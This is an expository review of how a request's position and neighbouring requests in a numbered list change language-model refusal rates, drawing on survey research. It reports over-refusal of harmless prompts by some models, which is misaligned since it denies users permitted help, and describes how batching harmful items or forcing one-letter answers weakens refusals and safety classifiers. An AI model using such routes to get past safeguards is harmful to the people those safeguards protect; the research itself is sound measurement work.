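# Order and context effects on refusal when requests arrive as numbered lists

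## Requests in a list and what it means to refuse one of them

Whether a language model refuses a request can depend on where the request appears among other requests (an order effect) and on what those other requests are (a context effect). A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its reply one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If a user sends ten questions in one numbered list, the model may answer the seventh differently than if it were sent alone. Usually only the wording or accuracy changes, but if the request is near the limit of what the model will help with, the model may answer it in one case and refuse it in the other.

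Survey researchers have studied similar effects in people for decades. Respondents answer a question differently depending on what came before it and where it appeared in the questionnaire. Before asking whether these findings apply to models, we need to define what it means to refuse one request among several.

### Refusals, over-refusals and harmful answers

A refusal is a reply that withholds what was requested. A model's own description of its reply is unreliable, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the material, or say they will comply and then withhold it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore judged replies by what they delivered. Of 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful prompts, 17% complied fully and another 4% complied partly.

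Developers train models to refuse some requests because a model that follows every instruction will also help with fraud or weapons. This training can also cause over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts ("kill a Python process" against "kill a person"). Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it lectured a user who asked where to buy a can of coke.

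Developers need to know the refusal rates for both harmful and benign requests, because a model can do perfectly on the first by refusing everything and on the second by answering everything. The two rates tend to move together. *Mood Matters* (2026) varied the grammatical form of requests and found that commands and plain statements drew the most refusals of harmful requests (100% and 98%) and the most over-refusals of benign ones (25% and 30%). Anyone looking only at the harmful requests would have called those phrasings safer. Similarly, a list position that raises refusals of harmful items may raise refusals of benign items too.

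The 2023 figures are out of date. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six current models 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturation, where refusal rates are so near 0% or 100% that an order effect can hardly show.

A third quantity is the harmful answer rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gives usable harmful content. It can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or giving harmful content. In one example in *Mood Matters*, a request for a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty produced a post about the wisdom the world would lose. When the request is harmless, such as how to kill a Python process, the reply is benign whether the model explains how or declines on grounds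 of violence. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, used this case to argue for labelling refusal and harm separately, and built an open classifier, WildGuard, that judges each independently.

### Alone, in sequence, in a list

There are three basic ways to put several requests to a model. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to models, names all three. In single-item mode, each question opens a new conversation. In sequential mode, the questions arrive one per turn in the same conversation. In battery mode, all the questions arrive in one message and the model answers them in one reply. From here on, these are called asking an item alone, in a sequence, and in a list.

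Take three harmless items: (1) name the capital of Peru, (2) explain how to get red wine out of a tablecloth, (3) write a two-line birthday rhyme for a dentist. This is what the model has in front of it as it starts each answer:

| Starting the answer to | Asked alone | Sequence | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | item 1 | item 1 | items 1, 2 and 3 |
| Item 2 | item 2 | item 1, its answer, item 2 | items 1, 2 and 3, answer to 1 |
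| Item 3 | item 3 | items 1 and 2 with their answers, item 3 | items 1, 2 and 3, answers to 1 and 2 |

The first item of a sequence has the same context as an item asked alone. In a list, the model has already read the requests about the tablecloth and the dentist before it answers the first item with "Lima". By item 3, the model has read the same requests in both formats, but in the sequence it wrote its first two answers before seeing the requests that followed.

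Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, put the list case into a formula. Let x stand for the texts of all n items and y with subscript t for the reply to item t. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so each reply can depend on every item's text and on every reply already written. Those are two separate routes by which neighbours can act. The experiments in the paper concern grading, with 25 items per prompt, so that by the twelfth item the model has read the 24 others and written eleven verdicts. When Xie and Alanwar swapped in the earlier verdicts from a different batch, 7–23% of decisions changed; when they swapped in another batch's texts, 9–26% did. Both routes carry traffic, at least for verdicts.

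People send lists mostly because it is easier to type five questions once than to open five conversations. Organisations also do it to save money, since every call to a model repeats the same instructions and items sent together can share one copy. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) gave the practice its name and reported costs up to five times lower with six items per prompt. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (Xu, Zhao and Xie, 2026) examined a news-classification task in which the shared instructions made up about 59.5% of the total cost with one item per prompt and 8.4% with sixteen.

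In social science, the savings from batching requests can determine whether a study happens. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call covers one text and one variable. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) reduce that to 4,000 by sending 25 texts at once and asking for all four variables together. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100. They were studying accuracy and treated refusals only as a nuisance, but they mention in their methods that one small model, GPT-5-nano, sometimes refused to classify at all when the batch was large, and that they added a system prompt to make it comply.

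The choice of mode affects the models' answers as well as the cost. When Kreutner and colleagues had models imitate American survey respondents, the list mode brought the answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model about 8% closer to the human distribution than asking each question alone. Some smaller models did better in another mode.

### One harmful item in the list

A list may contain both harmful and harmless requests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions alongside two sums, and describe three ways that models reply to such lists. The model may refuse the whole message. It may refuse the bomb request and do the sums, which Kim and colleagues call selective refusal and regard as the ideal. Or it may answer everything, which happened often in their tests, even with questions that the models almost always refused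 when each was asked alone.

A model can answer or refuse three items in eight different ways, and these three replies cover only some of them. It can also misread a harmless item and refuse only that one. Rao and colleagues thought this likely enough that they generated training examples of it for WildGuard, along with examples of true selective refusal.

Much of the existing machinery for measuring refusal gives one label to a whole reply. Under the rules that Rao and colleagues gave their human annotators, a reply that helps with some tasks and declines others counts as a refusal, while a reply that first refuses a request and then fulfils it does not. For a single request these are sensible rules. Applied to the bomb and the two sums, they produce this:

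| What the model does | Label for the whole reply | The harmful item | Sums refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | refusal | refused | 2 of 2 |
| Refuses only the bomb request | refusal | refused | 0 of 2 |
| Answers everything | no refusal | answered | 0 of 2 |
| Explains the bomb, refuses one sum | refusal | answered | 1 of 2 |

The first two rows get the same label, although one contains two over-refusals and the other none. If moving the bomb request from first place to last turned every full refusal into a selective one, the refusal rate for whole replies would stay at 100%, and a large order effect on the sums would go unrecorded. The reply in the last row is odd and probably rare, but it shows how poorly the label can reflect what we want to measure. WildGuard's separate harm label would mark that reply as harmful without identifying the item responsible.

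Changing the grading rule replaces one problem with another. The grader's instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count partial compliance that includes harmful details as compliance, so the last row would become compliance. Röttger and colleagues used a third label, partial refusal, for any mixture of refusal and compliance, and the grading prompt in *ALTSTEER* (2026) still uses it. The second and fourth rows would then get the same label, although they are the best and arguably the worst replies in the table. People also find partial refusals hard to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 48.57% of them.

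### Grading item by item

To measure refusal in a list, the experimenter labels each item separately. The experimenter splits the reply at its numbers, pairs each piece with the request it answers, and has a grader (these days usually another language model) decide whether the model withheld what that request asked for. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) score accuracy in much the same way in *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, problem by problem within one prompt. Scoring refusals requires one more rule, because a model that declines a whole list often does so in a single unnumbered sentence. That sentence has to count as a refusal of every item.

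A grader is a language model too, so its verdicts can also shift when it labels the whole list at once, though this would cost less than grading items separately. Xie and Alanwar assigned the same 2,000 items to different random batches of 25 and found that 11–22% of decisions changed, both for judging harm in social-media comments and for marking short student answers. Overall agreement with human labels hardly changed, so checking only overall accuracy misses the problem. The five models in the main experiment had 4 to 9 billion parameters; with four models of 14 to 32 billion, 6–15% of decisions changed. Even the majority verdict over fifteen random batches disagreed with one-at-a-time grading on 8.4–17.8% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt, and borderline refusals are surely ambiguous.

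*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports related evidence that batched grading lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The study seems to have batched several criteria for one answer, so the evidence is less direct.

If the grader in a refusal experiment sees the list, the order of the items can change the grader's labels as well as the model's replies, and researchers cannot separate the two effects in the data. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest how large the effect on the grader could be. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, flagged 92% of their harmful questions on their own, 63% inside a list of three and 27% inside a list of nine. Llama Guard 4 was also one of the three classifiers that graded the replies, but the graders saw the original harmful question instead of the list. Jordan, whose experiments present requests in sequence, took the equivalent precaution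 by showing each grader one request and one response, without the earlier turns. Two graders from different companies had to agree before a reply counted as compliance.

### Answer format, and some notation

Putting a request in a list often changes the form of the expected answer, as well as the request's neighbours and position, and the change of form alone can stop a model from refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and made an open-ended version by removing the options. They gave both versions to two 8-billion-parameter models, repeating each open-ended question eight or ten times. The Llama model almost never refused the multiple-choice versions of questions that it refused in most open-ended attempts, and it answered them correctly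 about as often as the other questions.

The drop in refusals came from the format instruction, not the options. With the options but no instruction about format, the probability that the Llama model's reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals do, was about 0.5 on the questions it usually refused. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut that to about 0.05. Epifantsev and colleagues probed the layers of the network and found that the choice of letter emerged within a few middle layers, whereas in the open version the tendency to refuse built up gradually over many. The evidence is limited to two small models, and the evidence on internal causes to Llama alone. The behavioural result still matters when comparing requests in a list with requests asked alone. Lists tend to come with format instructions ("one line per answer"), and unless the request asked alone carries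 the same instruction, the format may be causing the difference.

Some notation will keep the comparisons straight. Write p(i) for the refusal rate of item i asked alone, meaning the share of fresh conversations in which the model refuses it. Write p(i, k, C) for its refusal rate at position k of a list whose other items, its companions, are C. Three differences then matter:

- p(i, k, C) − p(i) is the total effect of putting the item in that list at that place.
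- p(i, k, C) − p(i, m, C) is a position effect: the companions stay and the item moves from position m to position k.
- p(i, k, C) − p(i, k, D) is a neighbour effect: the item stays put and a different set of companions, D, replaces C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses a question about opening a lock without its key 40% of the time when the question is asked alone in a fresh conversation. It refuses 25% of the time when the question comes third, after two baking questions, and 35% when it comes first, before the same two. When the question comes third after two questions about burglar alarms, the model refuses 60% of the time. Moving the question from first to third place in the baking list therefore lowers refusal by 10 percentage points (the position effect), and replacing the baking questions with alarm questions raises it by 35 (the neighbour effect). Compared with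 asking the question alone, putting it third lowers refusal in the baking list and raises it in the alarm list.

Because C is a set, p(i, k, C) averages over the possible orders of the companions. Xie and Alanwar treat that order as a separate factor, and it mattered in their grading data.

If a model always refuses a request sent alone, putting it in a list can only lower its refusal rate, and if the model always answers it alone, a list can only raise the rate. Requests whose rate could go either way are scarce. To find them, Jordan drew four more replies to every prompt outside the harmful tier that a model had refused once, and kept the prompts that the model refused only some of the time. This left between 9 and 144 prompts per model from a pool of about 7,000.

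## Primacy and recency: how position affects answers

Psychologists and survey researchers use "primacy" and "recency" to describe position effects in three settings: remembering a list of words, choosing one answer to a question, and working through a long questionnaire. The effects have different causes in each setting. A numbered list of requests only partly resembles any of them. Choosing among answers, the setting researchers have tested most in language models, is probably the poorest match.

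### Remembering, choosing and getting tired

The oldest findings on position effects come from memory research. In *The Serial Position Effect of Free Recall* (1962), the psychologist Bennet Murdock gave six groups of people lists of 10 to 40 words, at one or two seconds per word, and asked them to write down as many as they could in any order. He then measured how often they recalled the word at each position. They did well on the first three or four words (primacy), equally badly on the middle of the list, and best on the end, with an advantage over about the last eight words (recency). In *Two Storage Mechanisms in Free Recall* (1966), Glanzer and Cunitz had people count for half a minute before recalling the list, which eliminated the recency effect but not the primacy effect. The usual explanation is that the last words are still in mind when recall begins, while people have had more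 time to rehearse the first ones.

In a survey, the respondent doesn't have to remember a list for its own sake. She hears or reads one question with several possible answers and picks one. A response-order effect is a change in how often people pick an option when it moves within the set. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, measured it for questions with two options as

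$$d = 100 \times \left[P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{last}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{first})\right]$$

where P is the share of respondents who choose a given option. A positive d is recency and a negative d is primacy. Take their example, "Which is the more important problem facing the country: unemployment or crime?" If 52% choose unemployment when it comes last and 48% when it comes first, d is 4. It is also 4 for crime, because every respondent whom one option gains is a respondent whom the other loses.

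The position of a whole question in a questionnaire can also affect how people answer it, even when its wording and options stay the same. In a web survey reported in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey* (2009), Galesic and Bosnjak told people that the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put its thematic blocks in random order, so the same questions came early for some respondents and late for others. People who met a question late answered it faster, wrote less in the open text boxes and gave more uniform answers down a grid of items. Survey researchers tend to call this fatigue. Moving a question also changes which questions come before it, and their content can alter the answer, but randomizing the order of the blocks averages out much of that effect.

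### Settling for an acceptable answer

Survey respondents sometimes favor options listed earlier and sometimes those listed later. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin proposed an explanation in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), based on satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

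A careful survey respondent interprets the question, searches her memory, combines what she finds into a judgment and matches the judgment to an option. In what Krosnick called weak satisficing, a respondent still takes all four steps, but she looks mainly for reasons in favour of each option she considers and stops at the first option that seems acceptable. Most survey options are at least somewhat acceptable, so the one she considers first has an advantage.

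Which option that is depends on how they reach her. If she has a printed card, she starts at the top, finds something to be said for the first option and stops there, which produces primacy. On the telephone, the interviewer is already reading the second option before she has had time to think about the first. Only the last option has a silence after it. She therefore starts her thinking there, and it is also the option that she remembers best, which produces recency. (This is the one place where the memory effect enters the survey effect.)

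Krosnick and Alwin tested order effects in printed lists with the 1984 General Social Survey, a large American face-to-face survey that showed people a card listing 13 desirable qualities in a child. Some respondents got the list in reverse order. People chose qualities more often when they appeared near the top, and this effect occurred mostly among those with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

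An account that can explain both primacy and recency can be tested only if it makes a further prediction. The satisficing account predicts that both effects will be larger for people who find the task hard, for people who have lost interest, and for questions that take more effort to understand.

### 548 telephone experiments

Holbrook and colleagues tested these predictions on an unusually large set of experiments. The Gallup Organization routinely read a question's options in one order to a random half of its respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. Between 1995 and 2000, this produced 548 experiments with two-option questions across 149 telephone surveys, averaging 853 people each.

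Respondents generally favored options they heard later, as satisficing implies, but the effect was weak. Recency effects were statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments and primacy effects in 1.8%. The rest showed no significant effect. The mean of d was 2.19, so an option that half of respondents choose when they hear it first gets about 52% when they hear it last.

Holbrook and colleagues then looked for what made the effect larger.

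- **Difficulty.** They scored each question on its number of sentences, the length of its sentences and the length of its words. Going from the bottom of this index to the top went with an increase of about 18 points in d, though few real questions sit at either extreme. Options that were full sentences added nearly 2 points over single-word options.
- **Skill.** They used education as a stand-in for cognitive skill. The average effect was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had gone no further than high school or trade school, and 0.57 among those with some college. Difficulty also mattered a lot for the two less educated groups and almost not at all for the third. Age made no difference, which surprised them.
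- **Earlier questions.** Each additional question earlier in the interview went with another 0.03 points, so fifty more questions would add about 1.5.

The last of these results matters most for lists, but it may not apply to short ones. Some of Gallup's questions came after more than 70 others, and when Holbrook and colleagues kept only the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, the relation disappeared. Most lists of requests that people send to a model have fewer than 20 items, so the result would provide little evidence about them even if models could be assumed to behave like tired humans.

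All three are associations. Gallup randomised the order of the options but not the difficulty or position of the questions, and questions near the end of an interview can differ from those near the start in other ways. The interaction between difficulty and education is harder to attribute to such differences, because everyone in an experiment got the same question.

Recency also depended on the form of the question, and was about 1.5 points smaller when the question sounded finished before the options arrived. With "Which of the following...", people know to wait for the options. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds finished after the first sentence, so some people will already have an answer in mind when they hear the options. In recordings of 71 interviews, the interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of one such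 question, and for 0.32 seconds between the options of a question that ran on without a break. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one question of each kind and the difference was only marginally significant.

Holbrook and colleagues raise a second possible explanation for the smaller effect. People may satisfice just as much when the question sounds finished early, but some settle on the first option and others on the last, so the average shows no position effect even though both tendencies are real. Refusal rates averaged over several models, or over very different requests, could hide opposing position effects in the same way.

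### Response order when models answer surveys

Language models get their questions as text, like the respondent who reads the options on a card, so if they behaved like people, they would show primacy. Researchers have tested this mostly because they want to use models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024, first released in 2023). They reversed the options in 271 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, gave both versions to nine models, and collected 50 answers per version. They also tried changes that people barely notice, such as scrambling the letters inside words, to see whether a model that reacts to reversed options also reacts to other changes. Some of the models were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Developers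 had trained the others further to follow instructions or to please human raters.

| Model | Shift from reversed options | Shift from scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | +24.9 | −0.3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 2 13B, base | +45.8 | +11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | +5.1 | +3.2 (n.s.) |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | −9.8 | +12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −9.3 | +10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −0.5 (n.s.) | +15.0 |
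| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | +9.7 | +8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 (n.s.) | +16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | +11.9 |

(The shifts appear to be in percentage points; n.s. means not statistically significant.)

The table shows more reliably that models differ than which position each one favors. Tjuatja and colleagues treat a positive number as the human pattern, which for written surveys is primacy. But their formula subtracts the count for the first label in the original version from the count for the last label in the reversed version. Those labels belong to the same option, so read literally, a positive number would mean that the option gained by coming last. They also mapped the reversed answers back to the original order, which may explain the sign, but the description is unclear. Under either reading, four models moved significantly in one direction, three moved significantly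 in the other, and two showed no significant shift. For every chat model and both GPT-3.5 models, scrambling letters changed the answers more than reversing the options did.

The models also differed from people in which questions showed the largest shifts. People who hold an opinion firmly are harder to sway by changing the form of the question. Tjuatja and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty by how widely its 50 answers spread over the options, and correlated that with the size of the response-order shift. The correlation ran from −0.66 for the 13B base model, where the shifts were largest on the questions it answered most consistently, to +0.47 for the 70B chat model. These results don't support a general rule that uncertain answers shift most, so they give no basis for assuming one for borderline requests.

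Tjuatja and colleagues also wanted to include GPT-4 but had to give up. On average, only about 21 of every 50 replies were usable, and nearly a quarter of the questions got no usable reply. When they let the model write more than one token (a word or piece of a word), it tended to over-refuse, opening with "As a language model" or "This is subjective".

#### A consistent recency effect

The main recent test is by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, to nine models in 167,400 simulated interviews. The models ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They changed the wording or the options in ten ways, including reversing the answer scale.

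The researchers expected primacy but found recency in all nine models. When the first option moved to the end of the list, every model chose it more often. The increase ranged from 5% for the least affected model to 2,027% for the most affected, Llama 3.1 8B. Such percentages depend heavily on the starting point: a rise from 2% to 42% is an increase of 2,000%, while a rise from 40% to 42% is an increase of 5%. The main evidence for the finding is therefore that all nine models moved in the same direction. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to lean either way, they would all lean the same way by chance only once in 256 tries. However, models trained on much the same text are not independent.

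Larger models generally gave steadier answers, and most models were steadier on four-point scales than on ten-point ones. Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models' recency bias to that of people in oral surveys. Both favour later options, but the models received their options as text, and people who read options tend to favour the first.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, also found a recency effect, and their measure makes its size easier to see. They put 193 World Values Survey questions to one small model, Phi-3-mini. They either told it to answer as a member of some group ("a person born and raised in the Federal Republic of Germany") or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from such groups. They flipped the answer scale for a random half of the samples, then converted all answers to a common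 scale from 0 to 1. With the German persona, the mean answer was 0.48 in the original order and 0.27 in the flipped order. Across groups and methods, the gap averaged about 0.20, always toward the later options. That is nearly two points on a ten-point scale, whereas the 2-point effect in the Gallup data is a shift of two respondents in a hundred.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the small base model caused the gap, since the gap appeared under both methods of steering the model. They kept an even split between the two orders in their main analysis so that the bias would balance out. This removes the advantage of later options from a comparison between groups, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without any order, since every set of options has one. The average of 0.48 and 0.27 may not match any single answer the model tends to give.

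#### Letters, numbers and places

Options are usually labeled in order, with A first and B second, so a model that tends to choose the letter A looks exactly like a model with a primacy effect. ELLIS's *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* describes tests of 43 models on the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, in which labels and ordering governed the answers. For example, models favored whichever option was labeled A.

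*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, reviews experiments that separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. In one study, from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR, moving the letters among the positions showed that the letter mattered more. In another, by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 chose a single position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when the researchers averaged over all 32 versions of the prompt. *GYROval* concludes that the size of option-order bias in models is well established but its direction is still disputed. In a 2026 workshop paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, instruction-tuned models answered more consistently when randomly ordered options had no labels.

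This complicates the two recency results. Rupprecht and colleagues numbered their options, but their text and table of examples are inconsistent about whether the numbers moved with the options or stayed in place. If each option kept its number when it moved, a preference for a number can't explain the effect. If the numbers stayed in place, the model may have preferred the last number rather than the last position. Tjuatja and colleagues used letters throughout, which may partly explain why position affected their models in different directions. The age of the models may be another reason, since Tjuatja and colleagues tested models from 2023, while Rupprecht and colleagues tested models mostly from 2024. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

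Each request in a numbered list has a number as well as a position. The first item in an ordinary list is always numbered 1, so such a list can't show whether the position or the number affected the answer. An easy test would be to use bullets or start the numbering at 4, since neither changes what the user is asking for.

### From choosing an answer to refusing a request

Response order directly affects refusal in surveys that include "Don't know" or "Prefer not to answer" among the options, as many do. Rupprecht and colleagues counted a "Don't know" as an explicit refusal, so if that option comes last, a model with a recency effect will seem more reluctant than it is. They also counted replies that gave no valid option. On questions about how people perceive elections, Qwen2.5-7B gave no valid answer in 91.3% of cases even with the original wording. Reordering the scale would not explain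 so high a rate, which they took as a possible sign of content restrictions.

A model given a numbered list of ten requests doesn't have to choose among them. It can answer all ten or refuse all ten, and answering the first doesn't prevent it from answering the seventh. The formula for d therefore has no direct counterpart here. It would apply only if the user wrote "answer whichever one of these you like".

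Question order in a questionnaire is a closer match to request order in a list, because each question gets its own answer and researchers ask whether that answer depends on how early the question comes. But telephone respondents don't know what the later questions will be, so they are more like a model that receives requests one at a time than one that receives them all in a list.

"Primacy" needs a new definition for refusals, and it could mean either of two things. It could mean that the model refuses an item more often when the item comes first. It could also mean that the first item has more influence on how the model treats the rest of the list. For example, a dubious request at the top might make the model refuse the harmless ones below it, while the same request at the bottom does not. Recency has the same two possible meanings for the last item. In the memory experiments, primacy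 always concerns how well people recall the first word, not how that word affects the others.

The two can come apart completely. Suppose a list contains one borderline question, about opening a lock without its key, and two about baking. The lock question comes either first or third, and three invented models respond like this:

| Model | Place of the lock question | Refusal rate, lock question | Refusal rate, each baking question | Average over the list |
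|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| A | third | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| B | first | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| B | third | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| C | first | 30% | 35% | 33% |
| C | third | 50% | 5% | 20% |

Model A refuses the lock question twice as often when it comes first, without refusing more of the baking questions. Model B refuses the lock question equally often in both positions, but when it comes first, the model also refuses nearly a third of the baking questions. Model C refuses the lock question more often when it comes last (a recency effect), but refuses more of the baking questions when the lock question comes first (a primacy effect).

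The last column shows the number of refusals but not which items were refused. By this measure, all three models seem to have the same primacy effect, because they all refuse more when the lock question comes first. But only Models B and C would inconvenience a user with two baking questions.

In the notation introduced earlier, the first reading is the position effect on the lock question, p(i, 1, C) − p(i, 3, C). With the rates in the table it is 30 percentage points for Model A, zero for Model B and −20 for Model C. The influence on the other items takes one more comparison, because moving the lock question from first to third also moves the baking questions up one place each, and they might have positions that they do better or worse in. The experimenter has to replace the lock question with a third baking question and leave everything else where it is. Write w(k) for the weight of the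 lock question at place k:

$$w(k) = \bar{p}_{\text{lock at } k} - \bar{p}_{\text{baking at } k}$$

The first term is the average refusal rate of the two original baking questions when the lock question is in position k, and the second is their rate when the extra baking question is there instead. Primacy here means that w(1) is larger than w(3). Suppose the invented models refuse 5% of baking questions at every position in an all-baking list. Then w(1) is 0 for Model A, 25 for Model B and 30 for Model C, and w(3) is 0 for all three.

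## Assimilation and contrast: how neighbouring questions affect answers

In the invented examples above, a question about a lock led two of the models to refuse baking questions they would otherwise have answered. Survey researchers call such a shift assimilation when the answer moves towards its context and contrast when it moves away. The context may be the neighbouring question, the answer the respondent has just given to it, or both.

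*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) uses a Gallup poll from September 1997 as an example. Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first.

| Share answering "honest" | When the question came first | When it came second |
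|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points |

Respondents asked about one man first had not yet been reminded of the other, so the first column serves as the baseline. Clinton's rating was 7 points higher after a question about Gore, who was more trusted, and Gore's was 8 points lower after a question about Clinton. The ratings moved towards each other, which is assimilation. Contrast would have lowered Clinton's rating and raised Gore's, increasing Gore's lead.

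Respondents asked about Clinton first put Gore 10 points ahead (60 to 50), and those asked about Gore first put him 11 points ahead (68 to 57). A pollster who used only one order would have found a lead of 10 or 11 points and had no reason to suspect an order effect.

### Part of the thing, or something to compare it with

The most influential account of whether an earlier question causes assimilation or contrast is the inclusion/exclusion model of Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*. To judge something, a person needs an idea of the thing and a standard to compare it with. She forms both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily, and an earlier question brings certain facts to mind. If she includes such a fact in her idea of the thing, her judgment moves towards it. If she leaves it out, her judgment may move away, because her idea of the thing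 now lacks that fact or because the fact has become the standard of comparison.

Schwarz and Bless tested this with Richard von Weizsäcker, then president of West Germany. He was a widely admired Christian Democrat, but his office required him to stay out of party politics, so people could reasonably count him as a member of the party or as someone above it. Before rating a party's politicians from 1 to 11, some people had to name the party he had belonged to for over 20 years. Others had to name the office he held, and a control group got no question about him.

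| Earlier question about Weizsäcker | Rating of Christian Democrats | Rating of Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Which party? | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| None | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Which office? | 3.4 | 6.2 |

Weizsäcker, who was admired, raised the ratings of his party's politicians if the earlier question led people to include him in the party and lowered them if it led people to exclude him. The Social Democrats' ratings hardly changed. If people had used him as a standard of comparison, politicians of every party should have looked worse, so Schwarz and Bless concluded that the contrast came from people subtracting him from their impression of his own party.

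In another experiment, he and his colleague had people recall politicians involved in a recent scandal. This lowered their trust in German politicians in general from 5.0 to 3.4 on the same kind of scale, but raised their trust in three particular politicians who had nothing to do with the scandal from 4.9 to 5.6. The politicians in the scandal belong to the category "politicians" but can't be part of another individual, so they could only serve as a comparison when people rated the three. The experiment illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence because each condition had just eight people.

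A fact becomes a standard of comparison only if it comes to mind in connection with the quality that people are judging. In one experiment, people rated how typically German wine, coffee and milk are. Their ratings averaged 5.4 after they estimated how often Germans drink vodka, and 4.4 after they estimated how often Germans drink beer. When other people estimated the calories in one of those drinks instead, the averages were 4.4 after vodka and 4.5 after beer.

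Schwarz and Bless assume that people include whatever comes to mind unless something stops them. They may exclude a fact because it doesn't belong to the category, because they realise they only thought of it due to an irrelevant earlier task, or because the conversation seems to call for leaving it out. Since exclusion takes an extra step, assimilation should be more common, especially among people who are distracted or don't care. Experiments by Leonard Martin and colleagues found that people who were aware of the earlier task showed contrast if they were paying attention and assimilation if they were distracted or unmotivated. The model also predicts that a fact will have less effect on people who have plenty of other information.

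The model's weakness is that it predicts a direction only if we know beforehand whether people will group the subjects of the two questions together. The wording of the earlier question settled this in the Weizsäcker experiment, but nothing in the Gallup poll did. Schwarz and Bless expect people to treat each individual as a separate category, so thinking about one politician should produce contrast in judgments of another, unless people group the two together. Clinton and Gore ran the same administration, which would explain the assimilation, but that explanation is easy to find after seeing the result. The model could also have explained a rise in Gore's rating after the question about Clinton.

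### When one question contains another

Questionnaires often ask about part of something before asking about the whole, such as a person's marriage and then their life. In *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked a sample of German adults how satisfied they were with each. According to Schwarz and Bless's summary, the two answers had a correlation of 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. People who had just thought about their marriages used them to judge their lives, so happily married people reported more satisfaction with life than they otherwise would have, and unhappily married people reported less.

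The researchers then kept the marriage question first but introduced both questions together, as two areas of life that might matter for well-being. The correlation fell to 0.18. Speakers normally avoid telling listeners what they already know, and the joint introduction made the two questions part of one conversation. Respondents who had already reported on their marriages therefore seem to have taken the question about life to mean everything else. When the question explicitly asked about "other aspects" of life, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.20. Happily married respondents who got the joint introduction rated their lives lower than those who didn't, and unhappily married respondents rated theirs higher.

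One introductory sentence reversed the effect, even though both questions and their order stayed the same. Numbered lists also tend to come with an introductory sentence, and "answer these questions about home security" presents the items as more closely related than "here are some unrelated questions" does. If an experimenter changes both the introduction and the items, they can't tell which change affected the answers.

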